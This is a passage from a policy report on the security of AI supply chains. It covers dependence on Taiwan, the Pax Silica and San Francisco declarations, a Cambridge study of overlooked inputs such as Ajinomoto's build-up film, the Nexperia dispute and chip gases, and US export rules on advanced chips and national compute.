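Advocates of domestic capacity want plants under their own government's protection. They can point to Arizona as evidence that TSMC's methods work outside Taiwan. But Brackett warns that early investments may be wasted unless governments support the whole manufacturing chain for many years. She also thinks policy has neglected other kinds of chip. Field-programmable gate arrays, which customers can reconfigure after purchase, are used in defence systems and telecommunications. They depend on older manufacturing generations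 in which China has built a lot of capacity.

American support has been unsteady. In August 2025, the Commerce Department cancelled a contract worth up to $7.4 billion to operate a national semiconductor research centre. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the resulting reorganisation had delayed the programme by at least two years.

Schnapper-Casteras recommends both building at home and spreading production among allies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country". Even an American plant needs Dutch machines and mostly Korean memory, which supports his view. Spreading production would share the cost and reduce the damage from a single war or earthquake, but each government would have to trust the others not to keep scarce chips for themselves in a crisis.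 Clingendael adds that countries trying to attract TSMC plants have struggled to reproduce Taiwan's conditions.

The Council on Foreign Relations puts more weight on deterrence, arguing that Washington should use America's reliance on Taiwanese chips to make the case, at home and in Beijing, that Taiwan's stability matters to business. This can work before any new plant opens. But the Council also says that China's wish for unification doesn't depend on economic benefit, which weakens the argument. Chinese regulators are also considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their chips made abroad, including at TSMC. If China stops relying on Taiwan's plants, it will have less to lose from a war that closes them.

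Building domestic capacity may also weaken deterrence. If the United States could make all its own accelerators, it would have one less reason to defend Taiwan. This effect is small for now because American plants are far from able to replace Taiwanese ones.

A last group expects customers and suppliers to diversify without help. Their evidence is good for chip design, where high prices have attracted AMD, Broadcom and OpenAI. It is much weaker for the location of plants, since TSMC went to Arizona with public grants and under political pressure. A customer who pays extra for chips from a safer place bears the whole cost, while competitors who buy cheaper chips suffer only if a crisis comes.

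The four approaches fit different parts of the problem. Competition can reduce the power of a single chip designer, but moving fabrication and packaging needs public money. Deterrence is the main protection in the years before the new plants are ready, and its success is the hardest to measure.

### What Pax Silica commits governments to

The main diplomatic response is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

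In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories "encourage" partnerships in areas from minerals and energy to semiconductors and frontier models. Their firmest promises are that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology and that they intend to act against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". The text has no deadlines, budgets or penalties, and it does not require any country to share chips in a shortage. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*).

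A smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect two kinds of asset:

- Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor military advantage or economic leverage.
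- Critical infrastructure includes the ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms whose disruption could do significant harm.

They also proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in industry, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs, and security and resilience. The Chinese news site ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export controls. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports no immediate trade restrictions.

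These definitions are too broad to help officials much in choosing what to protect first. They cover the harm from a loss and the danger of hostile control, but not how many suppliers exist or how quickly buyers could replace them. A busy port with three alternatives nearby could qualify as easily as the only plant that packages a certain accelerator. The working groups could narrow the definitions later.

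Membership is a more immediate weakness. South Korea, with its memory makers, and the United States, with its chip designers, signed in San Francisco, but the Netherlands, home of ASML, was not among the first ten signatories. Ifeng, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow within days. Taiwan, which does most of the world's advanced fabrication and packaging, has signed neither declaration. TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reports that it attended the Pax Silica summit in June as a non-signatory, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts it as part of the grouping. Full membership is probably difficult for Taiwan because many governments don't formally recognise it as a state.

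Pax Silica also has little money compared with the cost of a plant. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, which would pay for about 1% of one Arizona plant. The fund is also meant to attract private and state investors, so the total invested could be larger. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system that checks cargo electronically, starting in Panama. The system might expose smuggling or speed up deliveries, but it won't produce more accelerators.

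Critics disagree about whether Pax Silica does too much or too little. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an exclusive circle and blockading the AI supply chain. According to the Euronews report that Tao cites, French critics see Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe" by tying it to American technology. Bean thinks the grouping is worth having despite complaints that it is unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States.

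Oil-importing countries went further after the shortages of the 1970s. Importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and members have agreed to share supplies in a severe shortage. Accelerators lose value much faster than oil, so large stocks would be wasteful. Governments could still agree in advance on who gets the remaining chips and packaging capacity if Taiwan's plants stop. The Pax Silica signatories have not yet made such an agreement.

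## Inputs that government AI policies do not name

The Pax Silica governments know that they depend on Taiwan's chip plants, but they have written far less about the films, gases and cheap components without which those plants or their customers would have to stop. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge measured this gap by comparing a map of the AI supply chain with governments' policies. Their main finding, according to Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026), was that about a third of the chain is "invisible" to governments.

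### What the Cambridge researchers counted

The work came out in two parts. A policy paper, *The invisible AI supply chain*, presents the map and the analysis of the policies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) gives the results for each country.

The map has 14 layers, from raw materials to trained models, and 137 elements. An element is a distinct input, capability, service or condition needed to develop, build or run AI systems, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. The Ukrainian trade magazine Kompyuternoe Obozrenie, in *Третину глобального ланцюга постачань AI уряди не помічають* (2026), reports that the team also listed 351 sub-elements and nearly 800 companies in 56 countries and territories.

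A country that takes part in supplying an element holds a position in it, and it can do so in two ways:

- It has a headquarters-linked position if a firm based there supplies the element, even if the firm produces it abroad.
- It has a territorial position if someone mines, processes, makes or delivers the element on its soil, whoever owns the firm.

Suppose a British company extracts helium in Algeria. Britain then has a headquarters-linked position in helium, and Algeria has a territorial one. If the company opened a second plant in Britain, Britain would have both kinds, but the researchers would count them as one position in the combined total. They count nine positions for Switzerland through its firms and one through its territory. Vietnam has one through its firms and four through its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Vietnam can license or inspect a foreign-owned plant,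 but the plant's owners abroad decide what it makes. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of position shows that a government controls the supply.

The researchers then read 117 policy and regulatory documents from 43 countries and territories, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They noted which elements each document names and sorted the proposed action into six modes. The helium examples here are invented.

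| Mode | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Commits public money | Pays for a helium reserve |
| Restrict | Bans, licenses or limits an activity | Requires a licence to export helium |
| Monitor | Lists or assesses something without obliging anyone to act | Puts helium on a watch list |
| Aspire | States a goal without a means of reaching it | Declares that it wants secure helium |
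| Require | Imposes a duty | Makes chip plants report their helium stocks |
| Facilitate | Removes an obstacle | Speeds up permits for a helium plant |

About 46 of the elements, slightly more than a third, appear in none of the documents. Roughly a third of all mentions concern four elements that a chip plant does not consume: public subsidies and state investment, the bodies that set standards and rules, the rules on where data may be stored, and national or specialised datasets. If governments had spread their mentions evenly over the about 91 elements they name, those four would have received about 4% of them.

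Most of the gaps are in what the researchers call the physical middle of the chain, which includes chip design, chip packaging and testing, AI server manufacturing, and accelerators that designers sell on the open market. Governments also hardly mention chip design software, although three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) dominate it. Liu and Turobov's explanation is that policymakers look at the "finish line", meaning familiar things such as language models and large investments, and overlook what makes those things usable.

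Britain takes part in 41 of the 137 elements, and its AI policy names three of them. According to Kompyuternoe Obozrenie, the British strengths that the policy does not name include chip design at Arm, industrial gases at Linde, health datasets and research on AI safety.

That last item is a little suspicious. The British government founded a public institute for AI safety in 2023 and has discussed the subject ever since, so a count with no British mention of it must be based on few British documents or a strict definition of naming. The study covers 117 documents from 45 governments and organisations, an average of 2.6 each. The absence of accelerators is odd for a similar reason, since American export controls have restricted sales of Nvidia's chips to China for years. The results are therefore better evidence of what AI strategies emphasise than of what officials know.

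Counting positions also doesn't show how much of the supply each country makes. A country whose firms make 1% of the world's supply of something gets one position, and so does a country whose firms make nearly all of it. Japan has positions in 69 elements through 101 companies, more than any country except the United States, and one of those positions matters far more than the count suggests. Japan's reviewed policies name three of the elements.

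### A film from a seasoning company

Ajinomoto, a Japanese company best known for food seasoning, supplies over 95% of the world's build-up film. The film insulates the many layers of fine copper wiring inside the base on which a packaging plant mounts the processor and memory. To make a base, a manufacturer presses on a sheet of film, drills tiny holes in it with a laser, plates copper over it and repeats these steps with another sheet.

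AI accelerators use much more of the film than ordinary processors because their bases are larger and have more layers. Using assumed sizes, an accelerator with a base 80 millimetres square and 16 layers of film would need eight times as much as a laptop chip with a base 40 millimetres square and 8 layers. A supplier that easily met demand from laptop makers might therefore struggle to meet demand from data centres. In June, Wang (2026) reported in *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs* that demand for AI chips was straining the supply.

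Two months later the film became part of a dispute between states. James (2026) wrote in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* that the company had told customers in mainland China to expect 30% less film, after Beijing curbed exports of rare earths. Chinese producers make less than 5% of the film that China needs. If Ajinomoto supplied the other 95%, a 30% cut would remove 28.5% of China's supply, and local producers would have to increase their output almost sevenfold to fill the gap. Customers would also have to test the local film before using it in expensive chips. Li (2026) writes in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* that such obscure materials could be as hard to replace as lithography machines and advanced processors.

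Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project, thinks that many governments have more bargaining power than they realise, and the film is her strongest example. But the company itself apparently told customers about the cut, and the strain on supply that Wang had described could explain part of it. To use the film as leverage, the Japanese government would first need legal power over Ajinomoto's exports, which is Farrell and Newman's second condition for turning a central position into power. For American and European buyers, the film is an indirect dependency because Japan is friendly but exposed to earthquakes and Chinese pressure.

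### The Nexperia dispute

The clearest recent example of a neglected input causing damage comes from the car industry. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple, low-cost chips for cars and household appliances. Its parent company is Wingtech. Before the dispute over control of the company, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that assembles and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

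The trouble began in December 2024, when the United States put Wingtech on its entity list, which subjects companies to export controls on national security grounds. In late September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiaries, including Nexperia, and pressed its allies to follow, according to Automotive Report's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling. Here's what to know*.

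At about the same time, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a Cold War law called the Goods Availability Act to take powers over Nexperia. He feared that Wingtech would move European production to China. Under his order, Nexperia could not relocate parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without the government's approval (Saha 2025, *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia*). The order became public only in mid-October, which is why some accounts date it to then.

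China's Ministry of Commerce responded in early October by blocking exports from Dongguan. Carmakers warned that their stocks would last only weeks, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*. Three companies that were not short of advanced chips cut back their operations. Honda's plant in Mexico stopped, the news digest asiabits reported. Nissan cut production and the parts maker Bosch reduced working hours, according to Particle News.

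A meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October led to the resumption of chip exports. The White House then announced that China would allow the exports, and China began to grant licences case by case for civilian uses. *China to Resume Nexperia Chip Exports, Dutch PM Schoof Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the Dutch prime minister confirmed on 7 November that deliveries would restart. Volkswagen received some of the first shipments. *Europe’s auto sector breathes again as Nexperia chip shipments resume* (newmobility.news, 2025) reports that Aumovio, a German car-parts supplier, applied for and received its own exemption, then sent chips from China to its warehouse in Hungary. A private firm could therefore obtain a licence once the governments had agreed that China would grant them.

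On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. Inayatullah (2025) reports in *Netherlands to give up control of Nexperia in China dispute* that the Dutch government called China's softer stance a "show of goodwill". Some reports at the time described the suspension as handing Nexperia back to Wingtech, but a Dutch court had its own case open, and a year later court-appointed officials were still overseeing the company.

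Meanwhile the company had begun to split in practice. The Chinese unit had vowed to operate independently, and in the last quarter of 2025 it started looking for other sources of the wafers it makes into transistors. By September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt a supply chain inside China and resumed work in Dongguan. The Dutch side regards this as sabotage. It is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

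In November 2026 the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering in the day-to-day running of Nexperia and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court's officials are sounding out investors about a stake in the company. The officials deny wanting to divide Nexperia, but Wingtech says they proposed dividing it.

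Governments knew a good deal before this started. Washington had listed the owner ten months earlier. The Dutch ministry had identified the company, had a law that let it intervene and was worried about continuity of supply, but it apparently had not planned for a Chinese export ban. Karremans acted to stop production from moving to China, when most of the chips already had to pass through a Chinese plant to reach a customer. Although his order could bind managers in Nijmegen, it could not stop China from blocking exports from that plant.

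### Gases for making chips

The gases used in chip plants are harder to notice than Nexperia's chips because they leave almost nothing a customer could see. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), a report by Chris Miller and Carl Jackson for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes these gases as the most neglected part of the chip supply chain. The $1 trillion chip industry depends on a specialty gas and chemical industry of roughly $5 billion a year.

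Miller helped interview Jackson, who has worked in the gas business for more than 25 years, for ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*. Jackson says a typical chip plant uses around 60 chemicals, nearly all of them as gases. Silane deposits silicon on the wafer, fluorine compounds cut away what the design doesn't need, and arsine changes the electrical properties of what remains. Nitrogen trifluoride cleans, and helium carries off heat. The plant can't run unless it has every one of these chemicals at the right purity, including any that may cost only $100,000 a year.

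A chip plant gets its nitrogen from an air separation unit next door, under a contract of 15 to 20 years. Its specialty gases come from several countries, usually on contracts of about a year, and the plant keeps barely any safety stock. Some of these gases corrode their containers, and others are so dangerous that local permits limit how much a plant may keep. The limit for hydrofluoric acid is about a month's use.

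Even so, several gas shocks since 2022 have done less harm than they threatened to. The first affected neon, which chipmakers use in the lasers of many lithography machines. Ingas, a company in Mariupol, Ukraine, reportedly supplied 25–30% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to PolicyRisk, until the Russian siege of 2022 shut it down. Chipmakers hurried to find other sources, and Miller says chip production hardly suffered. In 2024, an explosion shut a Japanese plant that made nitrogen trifluoride. Customers had to approve replacement suppliers, but Jackson describes the effect on the industry as small.

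Helium is harder to replace. Iranian strikes on 18 March 2026 stopped production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, where helium is a by-product of natural gas. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* says that the world lost roughly a third of its helium output, while Jackson puts the plant at about 15% of world capacity. Even the lower figure is serious because, as Jackson says, production only just meets demand. Helium also has to travel at −269°C in containers that cost $1 million each, compared with $50 for the steel cylinders that carry other gases. It starts to escape after about 45 days, so a detour of more than two weeks on a 30-day voyage uses up the margin, and chip plants cannot build large reserves.

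These cases suggest that how much of the supply is lost matters less than whether other producers have spare capacity and containers to ship their output. Nitrogen trifluoride producers have plenty of both, but much of the capacity is now in China. China uses about 8,000 tonnes a year, and one producer there can make 55,000. This surplus could replace supply lost to an explosion in Japan, but relying on it exposes other countries to a Chinese export ban.

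Jackson probably overstates Taiwan's dependence when he says that it is "100% reliant" on Chinese supply and that a ban on nitrogen trifluoride would shut its chip plants. Earlier in the same interview, he says that a typical plant buys from every region except China. Both can be true only if the Chinese supply enters further up the chain, as it often does. China controls 70% of fluorspar, the mineral that fluorine comes from, and ten or twelve of the gases may trace back to a single mine.

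Tungsten hexafluoride is an example of pressure at that level. Chipmakers use it to lay down tungsten, and Japanese firms were important producers. Ma (2026), in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*, reports that supplies of tungsten-based chip materials tightened when China curbed tungsten exports to Japan. Global Semi Research, a newsletter, argues that Beijing was aiming at Japan's military industry and that the harm to chipmakers was collateral. If so, a ministry that watched only for attacks on the AI supply chain would have missed the threat. The gas was still on sale in July 2026, although Japanese producers were reportedly giving up. But Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, report price spikes and say that approving a new source takes 18 to 24 months.

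### How an input becomes a surprise

Governments seem to overlook these gases partly because of how they divide work among ministries. Helium comes out of natural gas plants, and the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol was a source of neon. An energy ministry has reason to think about gas for heating and an industry ministry about steel, but neither has much reason to think about these by-products. The ministry that writes the AI strategy thinks about models and data centres. The American CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip plants, comes closer to covering these inputs, but Jackson has seen nothing in it for the chemicals that the new plants will need. China's equivalent, the Big Fund, spread about $120 billion across every level of the industry at once. That approach is wasteful, but it is also how China came to have so much spare nitrogen trifluoride.

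If no office is responsible for an input, nobody has much reason to collect data on it. The figures that do exist tend to be averages. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that a little over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates in China. A plant that bought just 5% of its supplies from China would still stop if that 5% included its only source of a gas it needed.

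Most companies don't have this detail either. Jackson says that in most cases chip plants don't know where the fluorine in their nitrogen trifluoride comes from. Their purchasing departments care about the specification, the quantity and the price. TSMC may know one or two steps further back, but the source can be six steps away. Contracts also often forbid companies to disclose what they do know. Sarah Cen, whose team built the map of 9,700 organisations from public documents, says in *AI Supply Chains*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, that confidentiality clauses hide many links. Organisations also disclose different things about the same relationship in different places.

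Under these conditions, a government may not hear of a problem until a factory has stopped, and by then it is late to start looking for another supplier. A chip plant that has a month's stock of a gas and must wait 18 to 24 months for a new source would go without the gas for 17 to 23 months.

This last step is the weakest part of the account, because market prices often move before factories react. Indium phosphide is used in the chips that send data as light between machines in a data centre, and China holds about 70% of the supply. When Beijing began delaying export licences, prices of wafers made from it rose by around 250%. ChinaTechNews.com's *China has 70% of a material AI needs, IQE’s CEO warns* (2026) observes that the shortage was visible in prices months before anyone commented on it. Tungsten hexafluoride prices also spiked while the gas was still on sale.

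Only people who follow the market for the input itself would see the warning. Jackson estimates that all the gases together make up around 10% of the cost of a chip, so a jump in the price of any one of the 60 gases would barely affect the price of a chip, as Akimitsu's argument about cheap inputs implies. (Jackson's estimate is far higher than the size of the $5 billion industry would suggest, perhaps because he includes nitrogen and the other bulk gases, and because chips sell for much more than they cost to make.) The prices of the gases are easy to collect, but somebody has to be paid to look at them.

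### Naming an input and preparing for its loss

Naming more inputs would help governments less than the Cambridge finding might suggest. All six modes in the study count as naming, so a government that only declares that it wants secure helium counts the same as one that pays for a reserve. The researchers record the difference, but the headline figure of one third does not show it. Monitoring also adds nothing to supply until somebody acts on the findings. The US government publishes figures on gallium every year, and American users still report only small stocks.

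Earlier warnings also did not prevent the shocks of 2025 and 2026. In August 2022, the consultancy TECHCET forecast in *Supply Tightening Expected for Specialty Electronic Gases* that nitrogen trifluoride and tungsten hexafluoride could run short by 2025–26. The date was right for tungsten hexafluoride, but TECHCET expected growing demand to cause the shortage, whereas the immediate cause was an export restriction on tungsten. The National Interest's *Critical Materials Can Make or Break America’s Semiconductor Supply Chains* also warned about gases and China's growing share of the market. In the Nexperia case, the American and Dutch governments had named the company itself. A government can list the right item but misjudge how its supply will fail, and the stock or second source it needs depends on the type of failure.

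Governments may already be attending to many of the 46 unnamed elements through other policies. The British government's *National Semiconductor Strategy* (2023) presents chip design as one of the country's main strengths, so the count of three British elements seems to exclude that document. American officials are aware of the importance of chip-design software, since in 2025 they briefly required licences to sell it to China. A critical-minerals programme can protect a chemical, and an energy-security law can protect a natural gas plant, even if the AI strategy mentions neither. A chip law can also seem to cover an input when it applies only to the chip factories themselves.

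Some inputs don't need a policy. If buyers can adapt to a shock within weeks, as they did after the Japanese explosion, a government gains little by spending money on the input in advance. AI servers are probably the easiest to replace of the mid-chain inputs that policies don't name, because assembling them takes much less specialised equipment than making the chips inside. A list of 137 priorities would also be open to Bromley and colleagues' complaint that calling everything critical helps nobody to choose.

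The evidence supports a narrower claim quite well. Unnamed inputs are dangerous when few producers make them, stocks are short and approval of a replacement is slow. Ajinomoto's film has few producers and slow approval of replacements, while helium has few producers and short stocks. For each such input, a government could usefully record which official is responsible for it, how many days stocks would last and how many months it would take to bring in a new source. None of this has to appear in a published strategy, and there may be good reason to keep it out, since a list of the shortest stocks would interest an adversary.

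Getting the numbers is the difficult part. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence institute RUSI, points to a model from software. Governments have encouraged software suppliers to provide a bill of materials, an inventory of every component in a program, so that buyers can quickly find out whether a fault affects them. Beykou, writing about the software side of AI, warns that constantly changing components are hard to inventory. Gases change less, which makes them a better candidate. A chip plant could require each supplier to state where the fluorine or tungsten came from, and a government subsidising the plant could make this a condition of the grant. Suppliers would object that their sources are trade secrets, so they might have to report to the government in confidence.

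Miller and Jackson don't think that the United States can make all its own gases. They recommend more varied sourcing, mineral reserves, some targeted investment in capacity, and second sources that chip plants approve before they need them. Approving second sources early is the most attractive option, because the wait of 18 to 24 months then happens before a disruption. But the resilience externality weakens a plant's incentive to do this, since the plant pays for the tests while much of the benefit goes to its customers. Early approval also works only if the two suppliers get their fluorspar or tungsten from different places, and most plants don't know whether they do.

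## National access to frontier compute

A country could secure every gas, film and mineral in the chain and still be unable to train a leading AI model, because another government can refuse to sell it the finished chips. Frontier compute means enough accelerators, connected closely enough, to train or run the most capable models. To have it, a country needs:

1. accelerators, most of which come from Taiwan's fabrication and packaging plants
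2. permission to import them, usually from the US government, whose export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that use American technology
3. data centres with the right cooling and networks
4. electricity, which for a large site means hundreds of megawatts
5. an operator subject to its law, which it can tell to put hospitals first in a shortage

A rich country can buy accelerators and build data centres, but it also needs permission to import the accelerators and electricity to run them. Permission depends on a foreign government, while electricity depends mostly on the country's own grid, so problems with the two need different remedies.

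### Where the compute is

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated the shares for May 2025 at 74.5% for the United States and 14.1% for China, a total of 88.6%. It estimated the EU's share at 4.8%, Norway's at 1.8% and Japan's at 1.4%.

Epoch AI gathered public information on 728 clusters (groups of connected accelerators). It kept the 417 with a known country, start date and speed, and added up their speeds by country. The clusters represent only 10–20% of the world's AI compute, so a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more. They include less than 4% of Google's custom chips and almost none of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Meta's. Epoch AI estimates that it found about 15% of the compute of major American companies and 20% of China's.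 Correcting for that difference would raise the American lead over China from about five to one to about seven to one.

The figure measures where the machines are, but later writers have used it to measure who controls them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that two countries "control" about 90%, citing CNAS. An American company's data centre in Finland counts towards the EU's share, even though the US government has authority over the company. Counting by owner also gives a different picture of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025.

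ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives a second 90% figure. It says that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. This is closer to a measure of control than the first figure, though it counts data centres and not their capacity. By either figure, the rest of the world has little compute of its own. Its developers can still rent American clusters, as Epoch AI points out, but only while the owners and the US government allow it.

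### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, a plan to ration compute by country. It extended American licensing of advanced AI chips to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy the chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused. The more than 120 countries in between faced a cap on their purchases.

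According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the cap for each country was 790 million total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 of them. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House offered to double the cap for governments that aligned their export controls, clean-energy policies and technology security with those of the United States.

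Every country in the middle tier had the same cap, whatever its size. India could have imported one H100 for every 28,000 people, and Malta one for every 11.

The cap did not apply to small orders or to operators that the United States had approved in advance. The Framework made it easier for a middle-tier country to host American compute than to acquire its own. Under the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), an approved American or allied company had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put up to 7% in any one other country. An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore have installed 70,000 in Poland, more than the 50,000 that Polish buyers could have imported under the cap. Polish companies could also apply for approval, but only for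 specified locations and up to a set scale.

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the rule's middle tier (DIGITIMES). In reply, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, defended the rule as a way to keep frontier training in the United States and close allies and to stop embargoed countries from getting chips through third countries.

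The caps never took effect. Companies had 120 days to comply, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In July it began promoting exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) says the packages still had to comply with export controls. Quantity limits nearly returned in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes a draft that would have set a simple process for orders of up to 1,000 chips and required a licence and prior approval for orders between 1,000 and 200,000.

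### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has no national caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Framework and adds two main controls.

A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, so the US government keeps some authority over American chips abroad.

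The second control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. As under the Framework, the easiest way for these countries to get a large cluster is to let an American company own it.

Singapore's position shows how little a diplomatic partnership guarantees. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new licences in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated the same day.

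A Polish buyer, by contrast, no longer faces a cap or a general licence requirement. The rules went from caps to non-enforcement to selective licensing in 22 months, about as long as the fastest country takes to build a large data centre. The rules may therefore change between the time a government plans a site and the time it equips it.

### National programmes and frontier clusters

National compute programmes are common, but most are small. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, and 80% of those that began in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment.

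The table compares two national efforts with leading American ones. The chip counts for the national projects come from CNAS. The figure for Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, comes from *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). OpenAI's total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The conversions to H100s for the national projects and Abilene are approximate and use Epoch AI's ratios.

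| Compute | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's training cluster, South Korea | 1,536 H200s | about 1,500 |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | over 4,000 Blackwells | about 10,000 |
| Former cap for a middle-tier country | any | 50,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, December 2025 | 100,000 GB200s | about 250,000 |
| xAI's Colossus 2, as planned for 2026 | 550,000 GB200s and GB300s | about 1.4 million |
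| OpenAI's total | mixed | about 1.7 million |

SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean-language model, for about 73 days. At the same efficiency, Abilene's chips could have done that training in about 11 hours. Even a country that had used its full allocation under the Framework would have had a fifth of Abilene's capacity.

Larger projects are planned in France, where a site would have about 500,000 chips by 2028, and in Abu Dhabi, where a campus would draw five gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what the leaders built years earlier. They estimate that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres combined have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

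A small cluster may still be enough for a particular task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than a model from Meta. The invented ministry's 4,000 accelerators would make a cluster about as large as Abu Dhabi's. The ministry could use it to run a capable model for its analysts, but not to train one that rivals the leading models.

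### Waiting for electricity

Electricity limits compute in a different way, because the delay usually has domestic causes. New American generators face a five-year queue, and data centres in parts of Britain wait as long or longer for a grid connection. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) explains that operators can install chips much faster than anyone can build substations or obtain permits.

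Developers can shorten the wait by generating power on site. Allowing for this, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the time from a project's approval to its first running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The figures are rough medians that exclude early planning and land permits.

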